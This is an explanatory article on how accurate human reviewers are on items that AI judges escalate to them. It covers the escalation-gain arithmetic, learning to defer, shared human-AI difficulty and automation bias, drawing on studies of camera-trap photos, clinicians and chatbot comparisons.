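# How reliable are human reviewers on the cases AI judges escalate to them?

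## What escalation to a human reviewer is and when it improves a label

An AI judge is a model that grades, compares or classifies items, often the outputs of other models. For example, it may mark a chatbot's answer as accurate or inaccurate, or pick the better of two summaries. AI judges are cheap and fast, but they make mistakes, so many evaluation pipelines accept the judge's verdict when its confidence is high and send the other items to people. Escalation, or deferral, means passing an item to a human instead of accepting the judge's verdict.

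Escalation directs human reviewers' time to the items where the AI judge is weakest, but it makes labels less accurate when the reviewers are even weaker on those items. How often that happens is an empirical question, though the arithmetic for checking it is simple.

### How the pipeline works

The judge first gives a verdict on the item and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1, which can be computed in several ways. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) used a judge that returns a probability for every permitted label, and took the largest probability as the confidence. If such a judge puts 0.71 on "answer A is better" and 0.29 on "answer B is better", its verdict is A and its confidence is 0.71. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, then took the most frequent rating as the verdict and the share of valid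 runs that produced it as the confidence.

The pipeline's operator sets a confidence threshold in advance. If the judge's confidence in its verdict is above the threshold, the verdict stands and the item belongs to the kept set. Otherwise, the item joins the escalated set, and a person's label replaces the verdict. If several people label the same item, the pipeline can use the majority label, the one that most of them chose. The finished dataset has machine labels on the kept set and human labels on the escalated set. Nobody reviews the kept set, so errors that the judge makes with high confidence stay in the dataset.

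The same threshold can produce very different workloads. Li and colleagues' pipeline, with a threshold fixed before the evaluation, escalated 25% of the pairs from RewardBench, a general collection of preference comparisons, and 65% of those from JudgeBench, which has harder questions of correctness. (It escalates to a stronger AI judge, not a person, but the mechanism is the same.) Confidence scores also vary in how well they separate wrong verdicts from right ones. One standard test measures how often a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. For this judge the figure was 84% when the two answers in a pair had matching styles, and 76% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

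The design is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out how a character-reading machine that can reject some characters should make as few errors as possible for a given rejection rate. Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, used a neural network to read hand-printed characters and marked a character for a person to transcribe if the network's strongest output fell below a threshold. They also trained another network to decide what to reject, but it did not beat the threshold as they had expected.

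El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification for this kind of problem, which is also known more loosely as selective prediction. They studied the trade-off between coverage, the share of items the classifier labels itself, and accuracy on those items. A classifier that abstains on its hardest 15% will look better on the remaining 85%, no matter how accurately the hardest items are labeled afterward. In an evaluation pipeline, those items still need labels, and errors in those labels count too.

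### The escalation gain

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference label, the one the evaluators treat as correct, whatever its source. If three specialists have ruled an answer "inaccurate" and the judge calls it "accurate", the judge's label counts as wrong, even if the specialists made a mistake. This hardly matters on easy items, but it may matter a good deal on escalated ones, since the specialists may have been unsure too.

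Let e be the share of items that the judge escalates, k the judge's accuracy on the kept set, a its accuracy on the escalated set, and h the accuracy of the human labels on the escalated set. The judge alone scores

(1 − e) × k + e × a

and the pipeline with human review scores

(1 − e) × k + e × h.

The kept set contributes the same amount to both. Subtracting the judge's score from the pipeline's score leaves the escalation gain:

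gain = e × (h − a)

This formula includes neither the reviewers' accuracy on an average item nor the judge's overall accuracy. Reviewers who are worse than the judge across the whole dataset can still improve the labels if they are better on the escalated items. Jain and colleagues measured such a case, with a rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. Reviewers who are excellent on typical items can also make the final labels worse if they are worse than the judge on the escalated ones.

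In an invented dataset of 1,000 items, the judge keeps 850 and escalates 150. It is right on 92% of the kept items (782) and 60% of the escalated ones (90), so alone it gets 872 items right, or 87.2%. The accuracy after human review depends on how often the reviewers are right about the 150 escalated items.

| Reviewers' accuracy on the 150 escalated items | Correct labels among the 150 | Final accuracy | Escalation gain |
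|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 93.2% | +6.0 points |
| 80% | 120 | 90.2% | +3.0 points |
| 70% | 105 | 88.7% | +1.5 points |
| 60% | 90 | 87.2% | 0 |
| 55% | 82.5 on average | about 86.5% | about −0.8 points |

If reviewers are 55% accurate, the team pays for 150 human judgments and ends up with worse labels than it started with. Even perfect reviewers would raise accuracy only to 93.2%, because 68 of the judge's 128 errors are in the kept set.

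Escalation improves labels only if reviewers are more accurate than the judge on the escalated cases. Suppose there are two possible labels and the judge's confidence is well calibrated, so that it is right about 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.6. Its confidence in the likelier label is never below 0.5, so its accuracy on the escalated cases lies roughly between 50% and the confidence threshold for escalation. With more than two labels, the judge's accuracy can fall below 50%, and reviewers then need less accuracy to improve on it.

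The formula uses average accuracy, so it can show a gain from human review even when reviewers make the labels worse on some escalated items. In the example, the reviewers' 70% accuracy could be an average of 80% on 100 of the escalated items, where the judge is 55% right, and 50% on the other 50, where the judge is 70% right. Human review would then add 25 correct labels in the first group and lose 10 in the second. Escalating only the first group would raise final accuracy from 88.7% to 89.7% and require a third fewer reviews.

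Learning to defer is an attempt to find those 100 items. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced it in *Predict Responsibly*, extending earlier methods that gave a model a fixed penalty for every item it deferred. They replaced that penalty with the loss the human decision-maker would incur on the item. They showed that the two approaches coincide if the human's loss is the same on every item, for instance because the human is always right. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma does badly on tumours without pigment. If the doctor does even worse on those tumours, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

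*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that the best possible rule is to defer an item when the expert's probability of being right on it is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. This rule compares h with a for each item. An ordinary confidence threshold uses only the judge's confidence and ignores how likely the reviewer is to be right.

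### Why people may find the same items hard

A team planning a pipeline can use its reviewers' overall accuracy for h only if their errors are unrelated to the judge's confidence. The escalated items are then effectively a random sample for the reviewers, so if they are right on, say, 85% of all items, they are also right on 85% of the escalated ones. With the judge right on 60% of its 150 escalated items, the gain would be 3.75 points.

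But people and the AI judge may err on the same items, such as blurred photographs and ambiguous sentences. This tendency is called shared difficulty. Where it exists, the items the judge is unsure about are also ones people are more likely to get wrong. The same reviewers, still 85% right overall, might be 88% right on the 850 kept items and 68% right on the 150 escalated ones, which would reduce the gain to 1.2 points.

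Reviewers' accuracy on the escalated cases minus their overall accuracy equals the covariance between "the reviewer is right" and "the judge escalates", divided by e, the share of cases escalated. The covariance is zero if reviewers' errors are independent of whether the judge escalates, and negative if the cases that are hard for the judge are also hard for reviewers. It could also be positive, if reviewers are more accurate on cases where the judge is unsure.

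Garris and Wilson's network read one badly written 3 as an 8, and a human reader could not make out the 3 either. Sending such a character to a typist does little to improve the label unless the typist can use the surrounding form to work out what the writer meant.

Measuring shared difficulty takes some care, because two accurate observers will match on most items even if they have nothing in common. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the case of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently. Both are right on 90.25% of items and both wrong on 0.25%, so their results match on 90.5%. Raw agreement, the plain share of items on which two observers match, is therefore a poor guide. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

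κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 chatbot answers acceptable and agree on 84 of the 100. Two people who each said "acceptable" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. The reviewers exceed chance by 2 percentage points out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. If each had called 50 answers acceptable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

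The gap between the two measures can be as wide in practice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with the three researchers as the human coders. They agreed on 90% of texts in a task about commercial issues and 88% in a task about fiscal policy. But their chance-corrected agreement was 0.37 on the first task and 0.73 on the second, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can take more than two coders. So a low kappa on an escalated set can come from one label being much more common than the others, as well as from confused reviewers.

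To measure shared difficulty, kappa can also be computed on errors. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared people with the image-recognition networks of the time, recording only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image. On two of their three sets of altered images, kappa between humans and networks was close to zero. If errors were that independent, reviewers would lose little accuracy on the items a network got wrong. But the result does not hold for every newer model. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports a correlation of 0.81 between whether Claude Opus 4.6 was right on an item and how many people got it right. The correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model with above-human accuracy, so how much difficulty people share with a judge depends on which model is judging.

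For text, which is what most AI judges read, Nakamura and colleagues have the most detailed evidence. They gave 13 language models the same written instructions as the human coders. In the seven tasks where human coding was more reliable, the models' average agreement with one coder was 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed and 0.66 where those two split. The pattern also held in the direction that matters for escalation, with 165 crowd workers disagreeing more on the texts that most divided the models. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) likewise found models less certain on the questions that divided human annotators. The effect is not always large. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and an AI judge giving two-way verdicts scored 0.80 where three or four of them agreed and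 0.755 where only two did.

Most of this evidence concerns agreement, and low agreement is not quite the same as low accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues argue that some contested texts have no single right label, in which case h and a are both measured against an arbitrary standard. Unclear instructions may also be partly responsible for low agreement. When the researchers rewrote one vague codebook with explicit rules for mixed cases, chance-corrected agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, so outside reviewers might gain less. But several of the models improved too, and a team that finds a low h should probably check its guidelines before blaming its reviewers.

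### How the judge's verdict can change the reviewer's

h depends on what reviewers see as well as on the reviewers themselves. Anchoring is the tendency to move one's judgment toward a value or verdict one has already seen. For example, a reviewer who would have given an essay 5 out of 10 gives it 7 after seeing the judge's 8. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when a reviewer reads "no factual errors", does not open the cited source, and lets a wrong date through. The term also covers missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

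A crude model gives an idea of what this costs. Suppose reviewers copy the judge's verdict on a share c of the escalated items, regardless of whether it is right, and decide for themselves on the rest. If h is their accuracy when they decide for themselves, the gain becomes

gain = (1 − c) × e × (h − a).

In the example, reviewers who would be 80% right on their own but copy the judge half the time end up 70% right, and the gain falls from 3 points to 1.5. If they always copy, the gain is zero. Copying also shrinks the loss from reviewers who are less accurate than the judge, in the same proportion. The model leaves out selective copying, though real people may copy more often when the judge is right or when it is persuasive. In blind review, the person decides before seeing the judge's verdict, so c is zero.

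Theoretical work on deferral has mostly ignored such effects. Madras and colleagues modelled the human decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box", and much later work on learning to defer kept that assumption. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues objected that earlier studies assumed people behave the same way in a human-AI team as on their own. In their experiment with wildlife photographs, reviewers' accuracy on deferred images changed with what they were told about the AI's prediction and its decision to defer.

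Reviewers' accuracy also changes over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's method tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers less when accuracy slips. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes human accuracy depend on the number of items the person has already handled, so each escalation affects the value of the next. In tests with simulated experts, both methods beat those that treat human accuracy as fixed, but the size of the gain with real experts remains unknown. If the reviewers in the invented example are 80% right on their first 75 items and 60% right on the last 75, the whole gain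 comes from the first 75, because on the rest they only match the judge.

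## Human accuracy on wildlife photos that an AI deferred

In a wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people who labelled photos that an AI had deferred were right about 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, where guessing gives 50%. Volunteers who had labelled both easy and hard photos from the same collection were right about 96% of the time. Selecting hard photos appears to lower accuracy enormously, although the two groups also differed in other ways. The experiment also compared four ways of presenting a deferred photo. Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy, and showing them its prediction lowered it.

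### The photos and the deferral rule

The photos came from Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap survey of a national park in Tanzania. The cameras take a picture when something moves nearby, but wind and heat also set them off, so about seven photos in ten contain no animal. Conservation teams want to remove these blank photos before anyone identifies species. The AI and the reviewers therefore had to decide whether a photo contained an animal, which is hard when the animal is camouflaged or very far away.

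The AI, a group of image models, scored each photo from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal. Photos scoring below a lower threshold counted as blank, those above an upper threshold counted as containing an animal, and the rest went to a person. To set the thresholds, Bondi and colleagues tried many pairs and used existing volunteer labels to calculate how accurate the human-AI team would have been with each. They chose a pair that deferred about 1% of photos. At roughly 109,000 photos a month, that meant about three hours of human work instead of 302.

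On the photos used to set the thresholds, an individual volunteer was 96.1% accurate and the AI was 97.2% accurate. The researchers had removed many of the blank photos from this set to balance it. Always trusting the right one of the two would have given 99.4% accuracy, so combining them could help. On a separate test set of about 150,000 photos, the rule deferred 1,297. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photos it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

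So the rule selected photos that the AI was bad at. If reviewers had been 96.1% accurate on those photos too, the gain formula would predict about 500 more correct labels among the 1,297.

### Accuracy under the four messages

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The participants read an introduction to camera-trap photos and practised on ten examples with the AI's help. Then they each judged 80 deferred photos, 20 in each of four conditions: no message, a notice that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, and both the notice and the prediction. Different participants saw the same photo in different conditions. Nobody told them that the AI had deferred all 80.

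The 80 photos were not a random sample of the deferred ones, and the AI had been right on exactly half of them. Bondi-Kelly lists the mix in *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*, a talk about the experiment: 20 photos of animals that the AI had found, 20 of animals that it had missed, 20 blank photos that it had labelled correctly and 20 blank photos in which it had reported an animal.

| Message shown with the photo | Participants' accuracy |
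|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% |
| AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 58.9% |

The last two figures follow from averages in the paper. Accuracy averaged 60.4% with the notice and 57.4% without it. It averaged 57.8% with the prediction and 60.2% without it. Both differences were statistically significant.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants concentrated more because they took the notice as a sign that a photo was hard. They did not record how long people spent on each photo, which would have helped to check this. The notice may also have worked partly by contrast, since participants saw it on only half of their photos. Reviewers in a real pipeline may receive only escalated items, in which case the notice would appear on every item and provide no contrast.

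Two experts who work with the Serengeti photos took the same survey, and both did better with the notice. But the messages' combined effects were somewhat different for them than for the other participants, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the study's specific results would hold for other datasets, uses of AI or levels of expertise.

### Why the AI's prediction did more harm than good

On photos that the AI got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing and 8.7 percentage points below their accuracy with no message. On photos that the AI got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. With equal numbers of each, the prediction lowered overall accuracy by 1.8 points.

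Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and right ones raised it by 5.1, but people may not have found the wrong ones more persuasive, because more answers could get worse than could improve. Without a prediction on the screen, participants were right on 66.3% of the photos that the AI had got right, so about a third of their answers could improve. They were right on 50.5% of the photos that the AI had got wrong, so about half of their answers could get worse. The changes amount to about 15% of the answers that could improve and 17% of those that could get worse, so people followed the AI at much the same rate in both cases.

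In the simple copying model, reviewers who copy the AI on a share c of the photos change their accuracy by c × (a − h), where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the reviewers' own. The AI was right on 50% of the sample and the participants on 58.4%, so copying on 16% of the photos gives a loss of about 1.3 points, most of the loss the experiment found. The AI was right more often on the full set of 1,297 deferred photos, where the same share of copying would give a loss of only about 0.7 points. If the AI were clearly more accurate than the reviewers on the escalated photos, seeing its prediction should help them.

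Bondi and colleagues attribute the loss to correlation between human and AI judgments. By the formula above, though, overlapping errors do not cause a loss by themselves, because the result for any given h and a is the same however the errors overlap. Shared difficulty matters because it leaves reviewers unsure about the photos on which the AI is also unreliable, and unsure reviewers are easier to sway. The researchers measured how much the AI swayed people with a conformity score, the share who agreed with the AI when they saw its prediction minus the share who agreed when they saw no message. The score averaged 0.08 overall, 0.116 when people had low confidence in their answers, and 0.045 when they had high confidence.

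The practice round may have made the problem worse. The AI was right on nine of the ten practice photos, so participants had reason to expect much more accurate predictions than they got. Those who saw only the prediction also had no sign that the AI was unsure. Adding the notice to the prediction recovered about 2.4 points, bringing accuracy back to roughly what it was with no message.

In a text-labelling experiment, wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy more than right ones raised it. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Some phrases, such as one about quality mattering more than brand, could have described either. The correct label was the product the phrase's writer had been describing, so it did not depend on later interpretation. On the ambiguous phrases, people were 69% accurate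 when the software declined to suggest a label, 76% when it suggested the right one and 42% when it suggested the wrong one.

The loss of 27 points was statistically significant, but the gain of 7 points was not. Here too, the wrong suggestions seem to have been more persuasive than the right ones. They changed about 39% of the answers that could get worse, while the right suggestions changed about 23% of those that could improve. The software's suggestions were always right on the clear phrases, so people may have trusted them too much on the others. About half of the people who received suggestions said they had not been influenced by them.

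### How much of the fall from 96% to 60% comes from selection

There is good evidence that the deferred photos were hard for people as well as for the AI. Even among these 80 photos, participants did 16 points worse on the ones the AI had got wrong. Their average ratings also rose with the AI's scores (correlation 0.27). This correlation is modest, but every score in the sample lay between the two thresholds, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

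However, no participant labelled any of the photos that the AI had kept, so this group's accuracy on ordinary photos is unknown. The 96.1% comes from other people, who had more information. Bondi and colleagues' participants judged single photos, whereas Snapshot Serengeti's daytime cameras took three pictures in quick succession and volunteers labelled each burst as a whole (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024, *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications*). A shape in the grass is easier to recognise as an animal if it has moved by the next frame.

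The scoring also favored the volunteers. The reference label for each burst was the consensus of up to 20 volunteers, so each volunteer's own vote helped decide what counted as correct. If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, each will match the majority about 69% of the time. With 20 people the figure is about 59%, and it stays above 50% for a group of any size. The Prolific participants had no vote in the consensus, so they would have scored 50% by tossing coins.

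The reference labels may have been least reliable on the deferred photos. Because one label covered the whole burst, a frame that the animal had already left could still be labelled "animal". Bondi and colleagues found 3 such errors in a random sample of 400 photos. That rate is low, but the deferred photos were only about 1% of the collection, so these errors could still be common among them. If the AI or a participant correctly labelled one of these empty frames "blank", the answer counted as a mistake. A handful of such frames among the 40 supposed AI errors would make humans and the AI appear to share a weakness. Experts can't always settle such cases either. Those who labelled 6,000 bursts for Huebner and colleagues gave up on 3.6% of them, for reasons such as darkness or vegetation hiding the animal.

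Even the starting figure is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Bondi and colleagues report 97.3% accuracy for individual volunteers, but their count of 15,990 human errors on about 150,000 test photos implies accuracy closer to 89%.

The artificial balance of the sample matters much less. The AI was right on 50% of the photos in the sample and 57.7% of those in the full deferred set. If participants' accuracy on each kind of photo stayed the same, they would be right on 59.6% of the full set, barely more than in the experiment. The sample's mix of animals and blanks was also close to that of the full set, where 603 of the 1,297 photos contained animals.

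The mix of cases could matter a good deal in other pipelines. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". An AI had deferred all of the images. Accuracy was 75% when smooth and non-smooth images were equally common and 65–66% when one kind made up 90% of the images. People did worse on whichever kind was more common. They were right on 62% of smooth galaxies when most of the images were smooth, and on 79% when few were.

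Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Deferral can easily produce lopsided sets, because models' predictions are often uncertain for the kind of item that was rarest in the training data. When the researchers set three deferral methods to defer 10% of chest X-ray cases each, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare positive cases.

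Selection probably accounts for much of the fall in the Serengeti experiment, but 36 points is likely an overestimate of the loss. Bondi and colleagues chose the deferral thresholds because the volunteers' existing labels would have improved on the AI's, so the volunteers must have been better than the AI on the deferred photos.

For a team that has to use reviewers like the Prolific participants, the cause of the fall in accuracy makes little difference. With 59.6% accuracy, compared with the AI's 57.7%, these reviewers would add about 25 correct labels among the 1,297 deferred photos, far fewer than the 500 expected from the volunteers' average. If the notice raised their accuracy by the full 3.5 points, they would add about 70. Either way, accuracy across all 150,000 photos would rise by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.

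Asking one person per photo is also the weakest form of human review. Huebner and colleagues describe the process later used by Snapshot Safari, the network that grew out of the Serengeti survey. Two volunteers can confirm an AI's verdict that a burst is empty, but if either disagrees, three more people vote. For species, up to 15 people vote on a difficult burst, and the research team decides if they still can't agree. On a test set with many rare species, adding volunteers reduced the AI's error rate from 34.9% to 8.7%. But on Thomson's gazelle, which closely resembles another species, volunteers raised the error rate from 7.2% to 9.5%.

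### When people do well on deferred images

Two experiments with everyday objects had very different results. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) used 100 photos, each with ten possible labels. The AI labelled 77% correctly, and people working alone labelled about 72% correctly. The researchers then combined the two sets of answers, using a person's label wherever the AI's confidence was below 0.717, the average human accuracy, and 87% of the combined labels were correct. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI made the result worse than the AI alone.

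Humans and the AI found some of the same photos difficult here too. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 6.5% of photos, but both were wrong on about 10%. Humans were still right on most of the photos the AI got wrong. The deferral rule was a simple confidence threshold, much like the one in the Serengeti experiment, so the different outcome must come from the images, the people or the AI.

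*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) compared people's accuracy on deferred and randomly chosen images, which the Serengeti experiment did not do. Participants from one pool labelled either deferred or random images, which showed 16 kinds of object under heavy visual noise. People were right on 67.1% of the random images and about 84% of the deferred ones, while the AI was right on 60% of the deferred ones. The deferred images were easier for people than the average image.

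This result is due to the deferral rule, a form of learning to defer. Hemmer and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a person would label an image correctly, and the system deferred an image only if that model was more confident than the AI's classifier. Final accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. The difference implies that the system deferred about 17% of the images.

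### Later tests of the deferral notice

Hemmer and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell people about the deferral. People who knew that an AI had passed the images on to them labelled 84.5% correctly, compared with 83.7% for people who labelled images from the same deferred set without knowing. The difference was not significant (p = 0.932), and the researchers concluded that awareness made no difference. But each group had only about 65 people, so they could easily have missed a gain of 3.5 percentage points, the size of the effect in the Serengeti experiment. Their participants also had less need of a warning to concentrate, because the images suited them.

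In a medical experiment, telling clinicians that an AI had deferred to them was accompanied by a new kind of error. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the clinicians decided whether to treat each condition. They did three cases without AI and then six with it. For some clinicians, the system hid predictions that were likely to mislead, nearly all of them wrong, and displayed a message saying that the model was deferring to them.

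On the decisions where the AI's prediction was likely to mislead, clinicians were 62% accurate without AI, 50% when they saw the prediction and 55% when they saw the deferral message instead. Hiding these predictions was better than showing them, much as in the Serengeti experiment. The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the change in the kind of error was. Clinicians failed to give a needed treatment in 31% of cases without AI and 42% with the message, while the rate of unnecessary treatment barely changed, from 40% to 41%.

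Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of an AI prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The system still showed its predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn attention to those. Neither effect was possible in the Serengeti experiment, where reviewers answered only one question about each photo. The clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. That fits Bondi and colleagues' idea that people treat a deferral notice as a warning that the case is difficult, but the warning didn't make the clinicians more accurate.

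Familiarity with such tools may help. The rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher with the message than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may explain little of the difference.

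## Human agreement on chatbot answers that AI judges could not settle

AI judges often have to decide which of two chatbot answers is better, and people agree less about the comparisons these judges decline to settle. Part of that disagreement isn't error, since two careful reviewers may want different things from an answer. When they do, a human label adds another opinion but doesn't correct a mistake. Wildlife photos are different because a photo either contains an animal or doesn't, so a reviewer's answer is right or wrong even when nobody can tell which.

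### How the judges abstained

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a chain of AI judges that abstain when people seem likely to disagree with them. Each judge estimates that risk by imitating a small panel of annotators. The researchers show the judge a few comparisons with one annotator's choices, and it predicts that annotator's choice on a new comparison. They repeat this for other annotators, usually five in all, and average the predicted probabilities. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the judge's confidence, which is low when the simulated annotators split.

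The researchers set the threshold using 500 comparisons for which they had human choices. They started very high and lowered it step by step, as long as they could be statistically confident that the judge's disagreement with people stayed under a chosen limit. A new comparison goes first to Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, then to GPT-3.5 and finally to GPT-4. If no model is confident enough, the chain abstains.

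One test used Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations in which users voted for one of two chatbots' answers. With the limit on disagreement set at 10%, the chain of AI judges decided 48% of the comparisons and matched the user's vote on 91% of those. It abstained on the other 52%, which an escalation pipeline would send to people, so reviewers would get more than a small group of exceptionally hard cases.

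### How much signal a majority share of 0.815 contains

To see whether people also found the abstained comparisons hard, Jung and colleagues took 600 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and collected new votes from 21 people with degrees who had passed a ten-question test. Three to five people judged each comparison, and the researchers calculated the share who chose the more popular answer. This share averaged 0.902 on the comparisons the chain had judged and 0.815 on those it had abstained from, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in the answers' relative length or shared wording, so these similarities don't explain why the chain abstained.

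A majority share of 0.815 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the share can't fall below a half and, with so few voters, even random voting would produce lopsided results.

| Voters per item | How often coin tosses give each split | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0: 25%; 2–1: 75% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4–0: 12.5%; 3–1: 50%; 2–2: 37.5% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 5–0: 6.25%; 4–1: 31.25%; 3–2: 62.5% | 0.69 |

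If every item had three voters, human agreement of 0.815 would be 26% of the way from the level expected under random voting to unanimity, compared with 61% for the judged items. With four or five voters per item, the figures would be 41% and 69%.

If the same proportion of people favoured the more popular answer in every comparison, that proportion would have to be about 75–80% on the abstained items and about 90% on the judged ones to produce the observed averages. A single reviewer would then side with the minority on one abstained item in every four or five. Real items vary, so the average could equally come from a mixture of near-unanimous comparisons and even splits. The true level of agreement may also be a little lower than 0.815, because people could skip an item if they had no idea how to evaluate it.

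A rough calculation suggests that one of these reviewers would not have improved much on GPT-4's verdict. GPT-4 matched the Chatbot Arena user's vote on about 78% of all comparisons when it judged every one. If it did as well as the chain on the items the chain judged, it must have matched the vote on about 66% of the items on which the chain abstained. Two of the new voters would have matched each other on roughly 63–70% of those items. The two figures involve different groups of people, and GPT-4's 66% would be lower if it did better than the chain on the judged items.

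### Agreement where newer judges disagree

Jung and colleagues' judges are now several generations old, but people also disagree more on the items that divide newer models. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 6,191 original riddles collected from 62 communities. One riddle asks for the name of the German 9/11. The answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), which refers to 9 November. Native speakers graded many of the chatbots' answers, and two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded most of the others.

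Two native speakers and both AI judges graded each of 4,018 answers. Where the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the speakers also disagreed 27% of the time. That was 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed, which implies a rate of about 3% for those answers. On the full grading scale from 0 to 3, the speakers gave different grades to 39% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, 5.1 times the rate for the other answers.

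Even so, human review looks more promising here than on the Chatbot Arena comparisons. If each answer has one right grade, and the two native speakers err independently and equally often, their 27% disagreement rate means each is right about 84% of the time. When two AI judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy is 50%. A native speaker would therefore be about 34 points more accurate than a typical judge on the disputed answers, or somewhat less if the speakers tend to make the same mistakes.

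The effect on the whole dataset would be small, though. The two judges' grades differed on less than 2% of all responses, which Nguyen and colleagues left unscored. Escalating these responses would also miss most of the judges' mistakes, because the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. For example, each judge rejected more than a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the reference answer.

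The political texts that Nakamura and colleagues studied are harder to rule on clearly. Where two of the three human coders split, the models' agreement with the third was only 0.66, and it was almost the same (0.65) in the seven tasks with less reliable human coding. There were only two labels, so the third coder always formed a majority with one of the other two, and the models matched that majority about two-thirds of the time and the lone dissenter the other third. The models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. On a scale from 0 for full agreement to 0.5 for an even split, their average disagreement was 0.075 where all three coders agreed and 0.250 where they did not.

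The lowest human agreement comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small study in which seven people compared pairs of chatbot answers, including 21 pairs that had divided AI judges. On those 21 pairs, any two people chose the same answer 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Everyone agreed on two control pairs that had not divided the judges. But the researchers selected pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, so 57.6% is a poor estimate of agreement on escalated items in general.

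### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Low agreement can mean that some reviewers are wrong about a fact, or that the question has no single right answer. The agreement rate alone can't show which. If two reviewers are each 84% accurate and err independently, they agree on 73% of items. Two reviewers would also agree on 73% of items if nobody made mistakes but 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other.

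If the reviewers are making independent mistakes, taking the majority of three votes raises accuracy from 84% to about 93%. But if their preferences really differ, more votes only give a more precise estimate of the split.

The items that Jung and colleagues' chain abstained from seem to include both matters of taste and questions with checkable answers. In one, a user asked for a joke about programmers and got two weak ones, and no source can settle which is better. In another, the user asked for the hottest temperature recorded in each year since 1900, and one answer gave a reading from 1913 as the record for 1900. The majority share was 0.75 for both items. Anyone with a reliable source can check the temperatures, so an expert ruling can supply the right answer for items like this, although choosing between two flawed lists also takes some judgment.

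Cao and colleagues' seven raters also said which answer in each pair had more of particular attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. On the 21 disputed pairs, they agreed on 92.8% of these comparisons, which suggests that they mostly saw the same differences between the answers but weighed them differently. The AI judges showed a similar pattern when comparing two answers about home workouts. Of the 19 judges, eight preferred answer A and 11 preferred answer B, yet all 19 found B more specific, and every judge with a consistent view on insight found A more insightful.

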